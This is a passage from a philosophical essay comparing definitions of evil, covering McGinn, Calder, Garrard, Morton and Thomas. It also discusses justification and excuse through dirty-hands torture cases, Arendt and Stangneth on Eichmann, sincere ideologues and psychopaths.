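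Singer and Benn argue convincingly that malignant motives involve no contradiction. But Kant's claim was about the incentives human beings have, and there may be logically possible motives that nobody has ever had. Singer admits that he can't see how to prove that any real act was malignant.

Real examples are hard to interpret. Singer describes Brandon Wilson, who killed a nine-year-old boy in a beach toilet around 1999 and told the court that his whole purpose in life was "to destroy your society". Wilson may have wanted to do wrong for its own sake, or he may just have hated society. Kant could say that Augustine and his friends stole the pears for the thrill, which is a form of self-love, and Augustine says that he would not have done it alone. But the thrill came from the wrongness, so the wrongness did attract them. If any pleasure makes a motive self-love, a person who enjoys helping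 strangers also acts from self-love.

Archer draws another complication from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which an SS doctor makes a mother choose which of her two children he will send to the gas chamber. The narrator guesses that the doctor had lost his sense of sin, and that he chose the most intolerable sin he could imagine in order to regain it and recover his belief in God. If so, he chose the act because it was evil, but only as a means to faith, whereas Satan wants evil as an end.

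Defining evil as the desire to do wrong for its own sake is both too wide and too narrow. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry cites Perrett as proposing that evildoers desire to do what is wrong. Russell's shoplifter, who steals out of defiance because stealing is wrong, has this desire but is nowhere near evil, and the same is true of Augustine stealing the pears. Barry points out that even a Nazi chosen as a model of evil probably had no desire to do wrong for its own sake. The entry adds that philosophers who require such motives sometimes say that they are discussing only "pure" or "diabolical" evil. That restriction is sensible, but it does not define evil in general.

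### McGinn and the destruction of the good

McGinn, in *The Uniformity of Evil*, defines evil as the intentional destruction of the good, which he uses in place of the less concrete desire to do wrong. Goods include life, happiness, knowledge, innocence, freedom, friendship and aesthetic quality. The evildoer must see that the thing is good and intend to destroy it as such, so McGinn doubts that animals can be evil. He adds that the destruction must not serve some greater good, so that the definition does not cover dentists. He also counts people who tolerate the destruction as evil.

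The definition handles envy very well. McGinn imagines a second-rate painter who breaks into a better painter's studio and burns all his work. He also considers slandering a good person a purer example of evil than murder, because the slanderer attacks exactly what is good about the victim. The victim need not even consider herself worse off. McGinn thinks it would be evil for a scientist to slip a rival a drug that reduced her to average intelligence, even if she were happy afterwards.

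McGinn says an act is evil only when the person destroys a good "as an end in itself". Ordinary theft is not evil on his account, since the thief moves a good from one person to another and would be just as happy to get rich without robbing anybody. McGinn says the same of a robber who uses no more violence than he needs.

That condition excludes people who keep slaves for profit. A slaveholder who wants his cotton picked cheaply would presumably be as happy with a machine that did it for less. Yet McGinn includes slavery in the list of typical evils that opens his essay. He also calls Macbeth evil for murdering Duncan, whom Macbeth likes and admires, in order to become king. But Macbeth, like the robber, could say that he would gladly have had the crown without the killing, so a condition that excludes everyone who harms others as a means excludes him too.

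McGinn's account also requires the Nazis to have known that they were destroying something good. He says that they covertly recognised the intellectual and cultural qualities of the Jews and couldn't bear the challenge to their own sense of superiority. Such envy surely existed, but it is a weak basis for judging that the Holocaust was evil. A man who shoots families because he thinks they are vermin does not see himself as destroying anything good. McGinn could reply that the man is deceiving himself, as many evildoers do, and sometimes McGinn would be right. But we can be confident that the shooting was evil without knowing whether the man deceived himself.

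The definition is also too wide, because McGinn sets no lower limit on how much good a person must destroy. In one of his examples, Liz lies to break up a friendship between two other women because she wants one of them to herself. He calls this evil, though not on a grand scale. By the same reasoning, a child who kicks over a sandcastle because it is better than his own has done a small evil.

Hazlett distinguishes two kinds of wickedness that help to explain these results. In wicked inversion, the wrongness of an act or the suffering it causes attracts the wrongdoer. In wicked indifference, it does not deter him. Steiner's definition, Singer's grade (a) and most of McGinn's examples concern inversion. But the slaveholder and the desk killer, an official who schedules trains to a death camp in the hope of promotion, are at worst indifferent, so a definition that requires inversion excludes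 them.

### Calder's unworthy goal

One way to include both varieties is to list the bad motives, as Kramer does with sadism, heartlessness and recklessness. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry, Formosa objects that people also do evil out of anger or fear, and that any such list will be incomplete or arbitrary.

Calder, who wrote the entry, compares the wrongdoer's goal with the harm to the victim instead of making a list. On his account, an evildoer must desire someone's significant harm, or a state of affairs that cannot exist without that harm, for the sake of an unworthy goal. A goal is unworthy if achieving it along with the harm would be no better than having neither.

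Take the informer who lies to the secret police to get his neighbour's flat. Suppose the flat is worth +10 to him and years in a labour camp are worth −100 to the neighbour. If the plan works, the total is −90. If he doesn't lie, he gets no flat and the neighbour isn't sent to the camp, so the total is 0. The goal is unworthy because −90 is worse than 0. Now suppose the neighbour was about to poison a reservoir and the lie was the only way to stop him. If stopping him is worth +1,000, the total is +900, so the goal is worthy and the lie isn't evil. The units are invented, but in most real cases the difference is so large that rough figures will do.

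Calder's condition applies to the informer even if he says he never wanted his neighbour to suffer. He wanted the arrest as a means to getting the flat, and the arrest sends the neighbour to the camp.

Someone who holds slaves for profit can make the same protest. But he wants people to work for him who cannot refuse or leave, and whose children he can sell. Nobody can be in that position without being gravely harmed, so he wants a state of affairs that includes the harm, however mild his feelings. Suppose he owns a hundred people, each of whom loses 100, and his profit is worth 500 to his family, for a total of −9,500. Under his condition, Calder can count the slaveholder as evil without calling him a sadist, which neither Steiner nor McGinn can do.

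Calder's definition also gives the right answer about several other people. The bored murderer's goal, whatever it is, can't be worth a life. The pleased liar harms nobody. Dave, who drove home drunk and killed a family of five, wanted only to get home, and he could have done that without hitting anyone. The desk killer wants his trains to reach the camp on time, which in the circumstances means that the passengers will die. Calder has to read "cannot exist without that harm" in this practical way, because it is logically possible for the guards to run away just before a train arrives and for the passengers to survive.

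Calder calls the relevant motive an "e-desire". To have one, a person must correctly believe that he is seeking someone's significant harm for an unworthy goal, or be someone who would believe it if he weren't deceiving himself. *Zlo, neznalost a teroristé 11.9*, a Czech summary of Calder's work on the September 11 hijackers, reports his view that men who had known nothing but indoctrination would not have done evil. But the hijackers had lived among Americans or Europeans long enough to have doubts, and he concludes that they must have suppressed them. So Calder can call a sincere ideologue evil only if the ideologue's sincerity depends on self-deception.

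Calder's condition usually excludes the factory owner who locks the fire exits. He wants his workers at their benches, and on most days he can keep them there without anyone being harmed. He meets the condition only if he has avoided thinking about fire because he knows what he would conclude, and even then it is a stretch to say that he *desires* the harm. The condition is probably too narrow here, as Singer's was.

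This arithmetic can also make too many goals count as worthy. The Czech summary gives harming one person to save five as an example of a worthy goal. But if a surgeon abducts a healthy tramp and cuts him up to give his organs to five patients, the total is well above zero, so on Calder's account the surgeon does no evil, though many people will think that he does. If small benefits add up, a minister who enslaved a hundred people to give twenty million citizens slightly cheaper shirts could also have a worthy goal. If each shirt was worth a thousandth of a unit to its owner, the benefits would come to +20,000 against harms of −10,000. Calder needs a theory of value that blocks this sum, and his definition of an unworthy goal doesn't supply one.

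Other cases suggest that the condition is too wide. Calder describes a significant harm, roughly, as one that a normal person would go to considerable trouble to avoid. Losing a job counts. A man who spreads a false rumour to get a colleague sacked because he wants her office therefore desires her significant harm for a goal that is nowhere near worth it. He is nasty, but "evil" seems too strong unless she loses much more than her job. Using Card's threshold of harm, the loss of the basics of a tolerable life, would exclude him without changing the rest of Calder's account.

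A stricter threshold doesn't help with a father on an overloaded raft who pushes off two strangers to make room for his daughter. If each life is worth 100, the total is −100 and his goal is unworthy. He has done something terrible, but few people would class him with the slaveholder or the torturer. Saving his daughter is a very good goal, though not good enough to justify two deaths, and this counts in his favour. Calder's condition treats a goal that falls just short in the same way as a worthless one. The strength of the father's temptation doesn't by itself excuse him. Formosa draws on Kant's idea that an act is less vicious the stronger the temptation to do it, to explain why a jealous husband who kills his wife and her lover in a rage may not be evil. But Formosa also points out that a sadist's craving can be overwhelming, and nobody thinks better of the sadist for that.

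If the father pushes off only one stranger, the two lives are equal in value. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry gives two versions of the condition. In the first, a goal is unworthy if achieving it together with the harm would *not be better* than having neither, so he meets the condition. In the second, the combination must be *worse* than having neither, so he doesn't. This difference in wording can hardly determine whether he has done evil.

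## Defining evil by missing restraint

Most greedy people could never torture a child for ransom, however much they wanted the money, because the thought of the child's terror would stop them. Some philosophers think that evil consists in lacking this kind of restraint, and that the motive can be as ordinary as greed or ambition. According to *A Conception of Evil*, the British philosopher Mary Midgley thought that evildoers need no special evil motive and only lack other motives that ought to have stopped them.

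Defining evil by missing restraint makes it easier to include the slaveholder and the desk killer, whom Steiner's and McGinn's definitions leave out. But some restraint has failed in everyone who does wrong, so a definition has to specify which failure counts as evil. Eve Garrard, Adam Morton and Laurence Thomas give different answers.

### Reasons that cancel other reasons

Garrard's answer depends on a distinction between two ways reasons conflict. Usually one outweighs the other. If a friend's wedding falls on the same day as a concert, there is more reason to go to the wedding, but the concert is still worth something, and it makes sense to be sorry to miss it.

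Sometimes a stronger reason cancels a weaker one entirely. In 1972 Peter Singer (not the Marcus Singer who defines evil by motive) imagined someone walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Wanting to keep one's clothes clean is normally a reason to stay out of ponds, but it is no reason while the child is drowning.

Garrard calls this metaphysical silencing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. One reason is so weighty that it takes away the force of another, whether or not the passer-by notices. Psychological silencing concerns what moves a particular person. It happens when one consideration matters so much to her that another stops influencing her. In a good person the two match, but they can come apart, as they do in some of these people at the pond:

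| Passer-by | Does the child's danger move him? | Do his clean clothes move him? | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | Yes | No | Wades in |
| Self-controlled | Yes | Yes, but less | Wades in reluctantly |
| Half-hearted | Slightly | Yes, and more | Walks on |
| Evil, according to Garrard | No | Yes | Walks on |

In Garrard's theory, then, an evil act has three features:

1. Some consideration moves the agent to act, such as the wish for clean clothes.
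2. There is a moral reason against the act that is weighty enough to cancel that consideration.
3. The moral reason has no influence on the agent.

The philosopher John McDowell used silencing to separate true virtue from mere self-control. Haug (2022), in *Silencing, Psychological Conflict, and the Distinction between Virtue and Self-Control*, notes that some virtue ethicists reject McDowell's view. It seems harsh to think less of a rescuer because, on her way into the water, she thinks about ruining her only good coat. But Garrard's definition of evil doesn't depend on this claim about virtue, only on the idea that some reasons cancel others.

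That idea handles a case that was awkward for Calder, in which a father pushes two strangers off an overloaded raft to make room for his daughter. The strangers' lives outweigh his reason for acting, but they don't cancel it. His daughter's life still matters a great deal, and a decent person in his place would see it as a reason to act. So Garrard can say that the father does something terrible but not evil.

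### The torturer, the slaveholder and the desk killer

Garrard's theory works best for the desk killer. The lives of the people on his trains cancel any reason he has to want a promotion, yet he thinks about the promotion and the timetable. Archer points out that this explains why such evil can look so banal. If the reasons against the act don't affect a man, he can do it in the same spirit as any other office task. Eichmann found the killing horrible to watch and refused to look into a truck full of corpses, but this doesn't count against the theory. A person can be horrified by an act without taking the horror as a reason against it, just as someone who faints at the sight of blood doesn't take his fainting as a reason against surgery.

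Something similar is true of a slaveholder who sells a woman's son without giving her grief any weight, even if he wishes her no harm. The theory also covers the sincere ideologue more easily than Singer's list did, because it depends on what reasons there are, not on what he believes they are.

Formosa thinks the sadistic torturer, who ought to be the easiest case, is a counterexample to Garrard's account. Garrard describes the evildoer as unable to "hear the victim's screams as significant", but the screams are very significant to a sadist, because he wants to cause them. This objection seems to misread Garrard. The victim's pain is a reason to stop, and the torturer can't recognize it as one, even though he hears her screams and treats her pain as a reason to go on.

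Formosa imagines a different kind of sadist, who causes more trouble for this definition because he feels all the normal barriers against torture and gets part of his thrill from violating them. Archer makes the same objection with Milton's Satan, who must see which acts the moral reasons forbid in order to choose them. Garrard could reply that Satan knows about those reasons without feeling any pull from them, as an atheist knows what counts as blasphemy. That may be right about Satan, but it can't be right about Formosa's sadist, because part of his thrill depends on feeling that pull.

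Archer's other example, the SS doctor in *Sophie's Choice*, supports Garrard's account more than Archer allows. If the doctor hopes the act will restore his sense of sin, then he is deaf to the reasons against it when he acts.

### A faint pang of conscience

Russell and Calder have a simpler objection. Suppose John, the half-hearted passer-by in the table, lets a child drown because he doesn't want to dirty his clothes, though he feels a slight wish to save her. Garrard's definition requires complete deafness, so by that definition John does no evil. Surely he does, and it is hard to see why a wish too weak to make him act should make the difference.

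Real wrongdoers often have such pangs. Thomas Jefferson wrote of slavery, "I tremble for my country when I reflect that God is just", and kept most of his slaves until he died. If he was sincere, Garrard's theory implies that his slaveholding was not evil, although the same slaveholding by an untroubled neighbour was. The theory also gives strange results about people who grow used to killing. Archer quotes Baumeister's observation that a first killing is typically upsetting, even traumatic, and that later ones produce less and less reaction. If so, a man who shoots a family every day for a month may do evil only in the later weeks, once the killing has stopped troubling him.

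One repair is to allow degrees of moral deafness. Archer's own theory of the evil person, which replaces silencing with detachment from moral concerns, does this. Eichmann was not wholly detached, since he once helped a half-Jewish relative emigrate, and Archer concludes that he was evil but less evil than Hitler.

However, ranking acts by degree of deafness gives odd results. Suppose the child's life should have a weight of 100 in anyone's decision, and clean clothes have a weight of 5 for John. He walks on, so he must give the child's life a weight of less than 5, which makes him more than 95 per cent deaf. Now suppose a kidnapper gives a ransom a weight of 60 and the children's suffering a weight of 50, when it should also have 100. He tortures them, though he is only 50 per cent deaf. If evil starts at 90 per cent, John does evil and the kidnapper doesn't. If it starts at 50 per cent,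 the definition includes both acts, but also many ordinary wrongs in which people give someone else's interests half the weight they deserve.

Allowing degrees would also conflict with a view that matters to Garrard, who holds with McNaughton that evil is "a property distinct from wrongness, however extreme". People who break a promise to accept a better invitation already give a moral reason too little weight. If evil only requires a greater degree of the same failing, it is an extreme case of wrongness.

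A better repair would change what counts as hearing a reason. John weighs the child's life against his laundry, and the kidnapper weighs the children's agony against the money. Both give the moral reason some weight, but neither grasps that it removes the other reason from consideration. If we called people deaf for this failure, they would still count as deaf even if they felt a pang. Jefferson would count too, if he weighed the freedom of his slaves against the comfort of his house.

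But this makes the definition much wider. Peter Singer uses the example of a drowning child to argue that people who spend money on luxuries while others starve act much like someone who walks past the child. If he is right, anyone who reads about a famine, feels sorry and then buys a coat he doesn't need has weighed a life against a coat. Garrard's original version may also be too wide, because many people throw away a charity's letter without feeling anything. Her defenders can say that distant need doesn't cancel our other reasons as a drowning child's need does. But whether Singer's argument succeeds is disputed, and most people who accept it still don't think that buying the coat is evil.

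### Is the theory too wide for small wrongs?

Formosa also objects that a theory of this type counts some trivial harms as evil, because small reasons can cancel even smaller ones. If a man on a train is trying to comfort his crying wife, that presumably cancels a stranger's reason to lean across them for a better view of a cow. A stranger who cares nothing for the couple and leans across anyway has all three features on the list, but he is only rude, not evil.

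Garrard can answer this with a requirement from her 2002 article, quoted by Hazlett, that the ignored reasons be "of the first importance". That excludes the boor, and probably also Russell's shoplifter and the man who insults a bus driver.

The theory depends on which reasons are of the first importance. The obvious candidates are that an act will kill, maim, enslave or torture someone. With that list, the theory contains a requirement of grave harm, although Garrard places it in the reason that the agent ignores. This even covers the failed bomber, since the danger to the people in the room was a reason of the first importance whether or not the bomb went off. But Garrard also wants to include the schoolyard bully, and a list loose enough to do that would make the definition too wide again.

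### Morton's barriers

Garrard's evil agent considers an act and fails to see what is wrong with it. Morton thinks the failure comes earlier, when the agent considers the act at all. A man whose business partner is ruining him may consider suing her or selling his share. Normally he doesn't weigh the reasons for and against poisoning her, because a barrier keeps him from considering it.

According to Morton, an act is evil when it comes from "a strategy or learned procedure" that lets someone deliberate without the barriers against harming or humiliating others that ought to have been there. The word "ought" matters because some barriers should be overcome. Medical training is a learned procedure for overcoming a strong reluctance to cut into people, but it isn't evil, because surgeons couldn't operate if they kept that reluctance.

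The definition fits what some perpetrators have reported about themselves. Archer quotes Franz Stangl, the commandant of the Treblinka death camp, who told the journalist Gitta Sereny that there were "hundreds of ways to take one's mind off it" and that he forced thoughts away by concentrating on work. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, said that he could not have remained a Nazi if he had continued to see Jews as human beings. Stangl is a difficult case for Garrard, since a man who has to force thoughts away is not entirely deaf to them. His pangs of conscience are no problem for Morton, who counts forcing them away as the strategy itself.

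Strategies like Stangl's are not hard to learn, which is why Morton thinks ordinary people can do evil. In *On Evil* (2004), where he presents the theory, he argues that people "disturbingly like you and me" commit most evil acts. Ordinary people have barriers, but they can learn ways around them from colleagues, superiors and practice.

Some evil seems to need no learning. If a soldier with no history of cruelty shoots a child on a sudden whim, we would still call this evil. Psychopaths raise a similar problem, since they may never have had a barrier to get past. Morton could drop the strategy requirement and require only that the barrier be missing. That would include the soldier, but also a jealous husband who kills in a rage, whom many people hesitate to call evil.

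### Telling evil from callousness

Morton wants to distinguish evil from other failings that do terrible damage. In *Atrocity, Banality, Self-Deception* (2005), he warns of a weak reading of "evil" that covers moral incompetence, lack of imagination and willingness to follow orders. In *Bad versus Evil*, he describes two people who he thinks act very wrongly but are not evil. One is the manager of a famine relief project who stays up drinking and playing cards, stores the planes' fuel where warlords can steal it, and so lets people starve. The other is a businessman who believes that people owe each other only what they have agreed to. He markets an invention that puts millions out of work and says, "Tough, that's business."

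The barrier theory correctly excludes the manager, who has not learned to get around any barrier and would be appalled if someone showed him what his carelessness was about to do. It excludes the negligent driver for the same reason.

The businessman is harder to exclude. He learned from certain philosophers how to think about other people's ruin without being troubled by it, which looks very much like a strategy for getting past a barrier. Morton could say that nobody needs a barrier against selling a better product, even if it ruins competitors. That is fair for most products, but a barrier against throwing millions of people out of work with no plan to help them doesn't seem excessive. If the businessman ought to have had one, he is evil by Morton's definition. The verdict therefore depends on which barriers people ought to have, which Morton's theory doesn't specify.

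Smaller cases lead to the same difficulty. Suppose a tabloid reporter has learned to trick newly bereaved parents into handing over family photographs. At first it made her feel sick, but now it is routine. She has used a learned procedure to overcome a barrier against humiliating people, one she ought to have kept. She is callous, but few people would call her evil.

Morton might not mind. In the earlier paper he argues that small cruelties, such as a pupil's delight when a disliked teacher sits on a thumb tack, can be slightly evil. He compares them to snow, which is water although we don't usually call it that. The comparison would work if we knew that the pupil's delight and the massacre had the same underlying cause, as chemists know what snow is made of. Morton thinks the motives behind political atrocities are exaggerated and combined versions of everyday ones, which is plausible.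 But everyday motives also lie behind promise-breaking and theft, so this doesn't show that the pupil's delight is slightly evil and not just unkind.

Thomas counts an act as evil only if it does serious harm, which excludes minor cases like those of the reporter and the pupil. In a 1993 book, he writes that a person's moral sensibilities would normally "get in the way" of such an act, but that they don't when the act is evil. Ordinary people can still do evil, since anyone's sensibilities can fail.

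If "get in the way" means preventing the act, then sensibility has failed whenever someone has knowingly done serious harm, as the father on the raft did. If it means making the act difficult, then the definition excludes the father because of his agony, but it also excludes a camp guard who feels discomfort and drinks to get through his shifts.

"Normally" is ambiguous as well. If it means "typically", a slaveholder in a society where respectable people buy and sell children would not count as evil, because his neighbours' sensibilities don't interfere either. Morton's "ought to have been in place" is better here, because it sets the standard by what people should feel.

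Thomas adds that evildoers delight in causing harm or hate their victims. Of the three, Thomas draws the clearest line between evil and callousness, since callous people typically do neither. But under this condition, the slaveholder who bears his slaves no ill will and the desk killer who hates nobody don't count as evildoers, because they are callous in just this way.

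## Justification, excuse and sincere belief

Nearly all philosophers agree that only a responsible agent can do evil, even if they disagree about harm, motive and restraint. A hurricane or a rattlesnake can kill people, but neither can be morally condemned for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this responsibility requires that the evildoer act voluntarily, intend or foresee the victim's suffering, and have no moral justification for causing it.

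The condition also clears some human beings. In 1843 English judges drew up the M'Naghten rules after Daniel M'Naghten, who had delusions of persecution, shot the prime minister's secretary. Under these rules a defendant is insane if a disease of the mind kept him from knowing what he was doing or that it was wrong. Suppose a man with schizophrenia attacks his neighbour because he takes her for a demon. He may injure her as badly as any sadist would, but he thinks he is defending himself, and it would be a mistake to call what he did evil.

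Someone accused of evil can answer in three ways. A justification shows that the act was right in the circumstances. An excuse shows that the person was not to blame for it, for instance because he could not have known that the medicine he gave was poisoned. An exemption shows that we cannot properly blame this person at all, which is how we usually think of small children. Each answer is sometimes valid, but people who took part in the worst crimes in history have given them too. If a definition excludes acts too readily on these grounds, it will leave those crimes out.

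### Torture in an emergency

In a 1973 article, the political theorist Michael Walzer imagined a newly elected leader whose forces have captured a rebel. The rebel probably knows where his group has hidden bombs in apartment buildings, set to go off within a day. The leader believes torture is always wrong, but he orders it to save the people in the buildings. Real interrogators rarely know that they have the right man, or that he will tell the truth under torture. For simplicity, suppose this leader knows both things, and that nothing else will work.

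If Singer is right that nothing evil can be necessary, the leader has done no evil. The reasoning seems to be that every evil act is wrong and no justified act is wrong, so no justified act is evil.

Philosophers who write about "dirty hands" reject the second step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, they hold that some very good ends, such as averting a catastrophe, require people to do evil, and that we should still call it evil. The current version adds that they want the person who does it to accept the guilt. Walzer would even like the public to punish the leader. Stephen de Wijze, whose robot torturer tested the harm requirement, calls the fitting emotion "tragic remorse". In *Punishing "Dirty Hands"* (2018), he looks to Leo Zaibert's criticism of modern theories of punishment for help with such cases.

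Remorse doesn't show that an act was evil, though it would be frightening if the leader ordered the torture and slept soundly. The philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out that a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own will feel far worse than any bystander, and that we would have doubts about him if he didn't. Unlike the driver, the leader chose to hurt somebody, but the man he hurt was threatening to kill hundreds of people and could have ended the pain by talking.

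The dirty-hands view is harder to reject if the victim is a child. Suppose the rebel will talk only if the police torture his six-year-old daughter in front of him. Some people will say that this is never justified, however many lives it saves, and Singer can then call it evil. Others will say that the leader must do it, but they will find it very hard to deny that someone did evil to the girl. For them, the torture is literally a necessary evil.

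In *Problems of Dirty Hands as a Species of Moral Conflicts*, Matthew Kramer holds that a problem of dirty hands always involves conduct that either is evil whenever anyone does it or would be evil if there were no agonising dilemma.

Part of the trouble is that "justified" can mean either that an act was the best one available or that it wronged nobody. Torturing the girl might be the best act available and still wrong her terribly. If a definition of evil excludes acts that are justified in the first sense, we can still say that the leader wronged her and owes her a great deal for the rest of his life. This seems better than condemning him in our harshest words for doing what we think he had to do. Kramer would disagree, at least about conduct that he thinks is evil whatever the circumstances.

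Whichever view we take, we must ask whether the act was justified, not whether the torturer thought it was. Singer's exception applies only to people who have fairly and fully considered everything they could reasonably know, which excludes most of those who claim an emergency. The Argentine officers could have said that they were saving the country, but their government ran torture chambers for years, with a staff of clerks and drivers, so it was not responding to an immediate threat such as a bomb about to go off.

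Someone can also carry out a justified order for bad reasons. Suppose the interrogator doesn't care about the bombs and tortures the rebel for fun, though he does only what is needed to make the rebel talk. If evil acts must be wrong, he seems to do no evil. Calder doesn't think evil acts must be wrong, so he can say that the interrogator does evil because he wants to harm someone gravely for his own pleasure. Many people will feel that Calder is right, though they could instead say that the interrogator is an evil man whose act was justified.

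### Thoughtlessness and Eichmann

The desk killer, who schedules the trains, has no justification, but he may seem not to think at all about what he is doing. Hannah Arendt made this idea famous in her account of Adolf Eichmann, whose 1961 trial in Jerusalem she covered for The New Yorker.

Ten years earlier, in *The Origins of Totalitarianism*, she had borrowed Kant's phrase "radical evil" and given it a new meaning. For Arendt, the Nazi camps made human beings superfluous, turning prisoners into living corpses who had lost all spontaneity and freedom. No understandable motive, such as self-interest, explained this. The aim was to strengthen total control and prove that everything is possible.

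At Eichmann's trial, Arendt saw a man who talked in clichés and worried about his career. In a passage that Barry quotes in *Wickedness Redux*, she wrote that apart from his diligence in seeking promotion, "he had no motives at all". She attributed his crimes to "sheer thoughtlessness", meaning mainly that he could not look at anything from another person's point of view. She distinguished this from stupidity. This thoughtlessness is what she meant by the "banality of evil" in her book's subtitle.

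Arendt told the scholar Gershom Scholem that she had changed her mind and no longer spoke of radical evil. But Peg Birmingham, whom the *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry cites, argues that Arendt never stopped thinking that extreme evil consists in making people superfluous, and that the thoughtlessness of men like Eichmann goes with it. This reading is plausible because radical evil is about what the camps did to prisoners, while banality is about the people who kept the camps supplied. Arendt could stop believing that such a terrible result needs equally terrible motives without changing her mind about the result.

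Singer suspects that Arendt was misled by appearances. Eichmann came into court with no visible blood on his hands, and Singer wonders whether Josef Mengele, the Auschwitz doctor, would also have struck her as banal if he had been caught and tried.

The historical challenge is more serious. In *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (published in German in 2011), the philosopher Bettina Stangneth studied the papers Eichmann left from his years of hiding in Argentina, including transcripts of long conversations in 1957 with Willem Sassen, a Dutch journalist who had served in the SS. In these, Eichmann says he would have been satisfied if the Nazis had killed all 10.3 million Jews on their list, and he describes himself as both a fanatical fighter and a careful bureaucrat. Stangneth argues that the dull functionary in Jerusalem was largely a part he played to save his life.

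Arendt knew that Eichmann had boasted about the killing, and she put it down to vanity. Vanity may explain some of what he told Sassen, but not all of it, because Sassen and his friends hoped to hear that the number of dead was a lie, and Eichmann disappointed them by insisting that the murders had happened. Stangneth's portrait of him is probably more accurate, though a fanatic can still think in clichés.

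If Arendt was right about Eichmann, a definition of evil has to include people who feel no hatred and take no pleasure in what they do. This need not conflict with Singer's claim that nobody can do evil through thoughtlessness, because the word covers two different failings. A driver who doesn't look before turning fails to notice something. Eichmann knew where the trains were going and had seen what happened there. On Arendt's account, he failed to take it seriously from the victims' side. That is no excuse, and Arendt did not treat it as one. She thought the court was right to hang him, and she answered the plea that he had only obeyed orders by saying that in politics obedience and support are the same.

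If Stangneth is right, Eichmann was a sincere ideologue. A definition that requires hatred can then count him as evil, but one that excuses people who think they are doing right may exclude him.

We may have needed the Argentine papers to learn how bad a man Eichmann was, but it would be strange if we had needed them to learn whether organising the deportations was evil. A good definition should therefore classify the deportations the same way whether he was a careerist or a fanatic. Garrard's does, since both are deaf to the reasons against killing the passengers.

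### People who think they are right

Ignorance is sometimes a complete excuse. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry takes an example from Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, in which a man on a country estate fires into the bushes and kills another man hiding there. If the shooter had no reason to think anyone was in the bushes, he is not to blame for the death.

Since Aristotle, philosophers have added that ignorance excuses only people who are not to blame for being ignorant. If the shooter had heard voices in the bushes and chosen not to look, his ignorance would be his own fault. Aristotle also thought that not knowing the facts can excuse a person, but not knowing right from wrong cannot.

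The sincere ideologue usually makes both a factual and a moral mistake. He may falsely believe that a people is plotting to destroy his country, and also believe that such a plot would make it right to kill their babies. Killing them would be monstrous even if the plot were real, so the factual mistake alone cannot clear him. That mistake is also rarely innocent, because he could have asked whether the babies had done anything wrong.

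David Jones, who wrote a 1999 book about moral responsibility in the Holocaust, describes a self-deceiver as someone who keeps himself from admitting what he would see if he looked at the evidence fairly. He may refuse to think about it, distract himself with rationalisations, never make the enquiries that would settle the matter, or ignore evidence he already has. Jones thinks that self-deceivers are at first aware of the moments when they turn their attention elsewhere, but may not notice that these add up to a project of self-deception. A person can therefore deceive himself without believing and disbelieving the same thing at once.

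The slaveholders of the American South are a good example. In 1835 a mob in Charleston took abolitionist pamphlets from the post office and burned them, and the next year Southern congressmen and their allies passed a rule that stopped the House of Representatives from considering petitions against slavery. Most slave states made it a crime to teach slaves to read. People who are confident they are right don't usually need to suppress opposing arguments. A planter who sold a woman's son could also find out what she thought about it without reading a pamphlet.

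Calder's definition covers self-deceivers like these, but it gives an awkward result when two ideologues shoot the same number of people. One suppresses doubts about the ideology. The other has believed since childhood, has never met anyone who disagreed, and has no doubts to suppress. On Calder's view, only the first may have done evil.

Some philosophers think that blameless moral ignorance is common. Gideon Rosen describes an ancient Hittite lord who buys and sells human beings and has never heard anyone question it. Rosen thinks that only a moral genius would have seen that the practice was wrong, so we shouldn't blame the lord for failing to. Rosen and Michael Zimmerman also argue that someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if he is to blame for the ignorance. He is to blame for the ignorance only if it came from an earlier failing, such as not bothering to ask, for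 which he is also to blame. That in turn requires that he knew the earlier failing was wrong, or was to blame for not knowing. Any blame therefore has to go back to a moment when he knowingly did wrong, and many slaveholders may never have had one.

This argument would excuse far too many people, and its weak point is the assumption that blame must start with a knowing wrong. We blame people for not caring about others even if they never decided not to care. A man who watches a mother scream as the auctioneer leads her son away has the relevant reason in front of him. If he doesn't see it as a reason, his failure is different from not knowing that someone is in the bushes. This reply also applies to the Hittite lord, though less strongly, since everyone he trusted had taught him to ignore such suffering.

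Barry discusses a similar contrast from Stanley Benn, whose account of malignity Singer uses. Benn imagines Aztec priests who sacrifice innocent people in the sincere belief that their gods require it. He does not consider them wicked, but he does consider Hitler wicked, because Hitler had access to the humane principles of the European moral tradition. Barry takes "access" to mean the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. This test is useful because it doesn't require us to find out how sincere anyone was, only whether they could have known better.

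Ronald Milo is more generous to sincere wrongdoers, crediting them with the "saving grace of conscientiousness". Barry agrees that they are not the worst people there could be. That may be true of someone who does a little harm out of a misplaced sense of duty. But conscientiousness hardly seems a saving grace in a death-squad commander who applies it to reaching his quota, because it makes him more dangerous.

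### Psychopaths

Psychopaths lack empathy, guilt and remorse, and are often deceitful and impulsive. They usually know what they are doing. Whether they know that it is wrong depends on what moral knowledge requires, which is disputed.

Motivational internalists hold that nobody can believe an act is wrong without being at least slightly reluctant to do it. Psychopaths seem to feel no such reluctance. On this view, they don't believe that torture is wrong, and know only that other people have a rule against it. Externalists reply that moral knowledge requires only the intellectual ability to tell right from wrong, which psychopaths have.

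If the internalists are right and the M'Naghten rules apply to morality, psychopaths do no evil. This conclusion is uncomfortable because the sadistic torturer was supposed to be the clearest case of evil, and now we would need a psychiatric assessment of him before we could say whether his act was evil. Benn describes the psychopath as someone to whom moral distinctions that don't refer to himself are "simply unintelligible", and Barry doubts that such a person is evil, at least on account of his psychopathy. Singer quotes with approval the forensic psychologist Barbara Kirwin, who says of the serial killers Ted Bundy and Jeffrey Dahmer, "They were not crazy; they were evil". Kirwin thinks that psychopathic criminals can obey the law and choose not to.

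Kirwin's point doesn't quite settle the question, because someone can obey a rule without understanding why it matters. But the psychopath who tortures a stranger for fun knows that she is in agony and desperately wants him to stop. Those facts are most of what makes torture wrong, and knowing them seems enough to make him very different from the man who thinks he is fighting a demon.

### JoJo and Robert Harris

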